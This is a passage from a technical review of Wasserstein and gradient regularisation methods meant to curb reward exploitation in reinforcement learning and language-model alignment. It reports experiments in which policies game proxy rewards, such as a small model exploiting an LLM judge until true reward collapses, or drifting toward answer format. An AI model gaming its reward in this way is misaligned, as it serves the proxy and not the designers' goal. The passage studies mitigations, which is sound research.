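| are easy to compress | −1.30, 2.9 | −0.95, 161.9 | −1.28, 60.3 | −0.86, 175.1 |
| a classifier labels as dogs | −7.71, 2.9 | −0.87, 67.7 | −8.18, 2.9 | −5.56, 35.3 |

The Wasserstein method earned the highest reward on two of the three tasks, but its FID worsened from 2.9 to at least 56 on all three. A noisy image is hard to compress and a blank one is easy, so high rewards on the first two tasks may have little to do with realism. The dog task is harder to interpret because, if the comparison images include all ten classes in the collection, a generator that draws only perfect dogs will also have a poor FID.

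FID is a squared W2 distance between two Gaussians fitted to features that a neural network extracts from the images. Training instead penalises the distance between pixel values. A small change in pixel values can greatly change the features that make a picture look real, so limiting steps by pixel distance does little to protect those features.

The table does not report a separate true reward or results over the course of training, so it cannot show whether Wasserstein steps delayed exploitation. It also includes no competing method that constrains the same update with KL.

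### Giving words a distance

Language models cannot use an update like WPO's, which follows the slope ∂Q/∂a, because their actions are discrete tokens. "Cat" and "kitten" each have an action value, but there is no token between them, so the slope does not exist. The finite-action version of transport still works because it needs only a table of ground costs between tokens.

This table can come from a trained language model, which represents every token by an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. Tokens with related uses tend to have nearby vectors. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses the straight-line distance between embeddings as the ground cost and replaces the usual KL reference penalty with a Wasserstein one. Both the KL and Wasserstein versions use PPO's clipping to restrain each step, so the experiment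 tests the penalty on distance from the starting policy, not the limit on step size.

Suppose the original model answers a question about a picture with "cat" with probability 1. Let "kitten" be at distance 1 from "cat", and "table" at distance 5. The Wasserstein distance from the original model is 1 if training moves all the probability to "kitten", and 5 if training moves it all to "table". The KL divergence from the original model is infinite in both cases.

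The method turns this distance into a price for each token. Every time the model generates a token y, training subtracts β · φ(y) from the reward, where φ(y) is the rate at which the total transport cost rises as probability moves onto y. In the example, φ is 0 for "cat", 1 for "kitten" and 5 for "table", apart from a small entropy term. Na and colleagues compute φ with the Sinkhorn method, which uses the same entropy smoothing as the Sinkhorn trust region of Song and colleagues. (Their printed formula for φ has a minus sign that contradicts the definitions around it. The penalties they measured rose along with KL, which suggests that the code is correct.)

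A full table of distances between 100,000 tokens would have ten billion entries, so Na and colleagues store only the distances from each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and treat all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position in the answer, they consider the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the sampled token, and pool the rest. With these shortcuts, a training step takes only 2.5 per cent longer than with a KL penalty.

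Embedding distance does not always track changes in meaning. Tokens such as "increase" and "decrease", or "7" and "8", appear in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings. Replacing one with the other can make a correct answer wrong while adding little to the penalty. The penalty is also a sum over single tokens, so many substitutions with small penalties can together produce a very different answer.

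### Win rates against a KL penalty

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations, using rewards from a learned reward model. A separate model, GPT-4, then compared the trained policies' answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the Wasserstein penalty to the one trained with the KL penalty.

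| Task | Model | Share preferring Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| summaries | Gemma-2B | 60.8% |
| conversation | Gemma-2B | 61.6% |
| conversation | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 56.0% |
| summaries | Gemma-7B | 53.2% |

Training did not use GPT-4's judgements, so they can stand in for true reward. Each Gemma-2B result comes from 250 comparisons, which gives a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so the preference there is clear. If the test for Gemma-7B was the same size, its result is consistent with no difference. The paper's error ranges come from repeating the evaluation and do not include variation between training runs.

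The Wasserstein policy's higher win rate may mean that it exploited the reward model less, or that it learned more in the same amount of training. Distinguishing these explanations would require both the proxy reward and GPT-4's judgement at several points during training, but the comparison covers only the finished policies. The two penalties also differed in how strictly they restrained the policy. After scaling by their chosen weights, the Wasserstein penalty rose only about 0.58 times as fast as the KL penalty on the summarisation task. Na and colleagues tuned both weights over the same grid, which reduces this problem but leaves the two policies at unequal distances from the starting policy.

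One of their baselines comes close to isolating the ground cost. Total variation, the Wasserstein distance under a uniform cost of 1, ignores meaning. The policy with a total variation penalty beat the KL policy in only 5.2 per cent of summary comparisons and 37.6 per cent of conversations, far below the results with embedding costs. But the two penalties also use different formulas. The total variation version charges a sampled token

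½ · | 1 − (original probability / current probability) |,

which can become enormous for a token that the current policy rarely chooses. A transport price for the same distance would never differ by more than 1 between tokens. Na and colleagues themselves blame unstable probability ratios for the poor results on summaries, so the gap may owe more to the formula than to the meaning of words.

Other tests also leave the role of distance uncertain. The Sinkhorn method improves its estimate through repeated passes, and the main summary experiment used ten, which gave a win rate of 60.8 per cent against KL. Five passes gave only 32.8 per cent, which suggests that a badly estimated distance does harm. But thirty passes gave 53.6 per cent, also lower than the result with ten, although more passes should bring the estimate closer to the true optimum. Replacing straight-line distance with the angle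 between embeddings gave 64.4 per cent.

The larger CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79 per cent of programming problems with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32 per cent with the KL penalty. The reward in this experiment came from running the programs against tests, so it was much closer to the designers' goal. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Na and colleagues also found that the ten most likely next tokens were closer together in embedding space under their penalty, with an average distance of 3.59 against 3.78 for KL in one comparison. They interpret this as greater semantic coherence, but it could equally mean that the model's likely next tokens are less varied. Neither interpretation shows whether the policy exploits its reward.

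### Less exploitation without a distance limit

Methods that leave the distance measure alone can also reduce exploitation, which makes it risky to credit Wasserstein distance for every improvement over a KL baseline. Besides the reference resets described earlier, Ackermann and colleagues tested *gradient regularisation*, which drops the KL penalty and maximises

average proxy reward − γ · | gradient of that average |²,

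where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. This favours policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change. To estimate the effect of the new term, the algorithm computes the gradient twice, at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones, and compares the results.

The justification is that sharp peaks in a proxy are often errors. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most 0.5 between two very similar answers, but the proxy gives them scores that differ by more than 2. At least one of those scores must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the proxy's error in predicting preferences. With σ for the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference, the excess error is at least

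2 · ( σ(2) − σ(0.5) )² ≈ 0.13

times the share of answer pairs with such a jump. A policy that avoids sharp regions produces fewer of these pairs, so this source of error shrinks.

Ackermann and colleagues track true reward in their experiments, which include school mathematics problems with known answers and a language model as the judge. In one run with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge and true reward collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. They report that it also did better than a KL penalty when training used a preference model, and that it stopped policies from focusing on answer format when a fixed rule scored the answers.

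This argument for gradient regularisation, like the case for a Wasserstein trust region, assumes that similar actions have similar true values. But a transport flow moves actions fastest where the proxy is steepest, while gradient regularisation steers the policy away from such places. Gradient regularisation should therefore help most against errors like the narrow false bump and least against a broad, gentle false slope. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the method keeps a policy out of regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. Their proof also assumes a Gaussian policy with continuous actions, so for language models the support is experimental.

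Wasserstein distance can also be used to correct the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a robust correction to the proxy reward before optimising it, to prepare for the worst case within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the estimate. The paper describes a KL reference penalty as a last resort, because the penalty only narrows the set of policies over which a wrong reward is maximised. The same objection applies to a Wasserstein reference penalty. A corrected reward can be combined with either kind of limit on the policy, so this use of Wasserstein distance does not help to choose between transport and reweighting updates.
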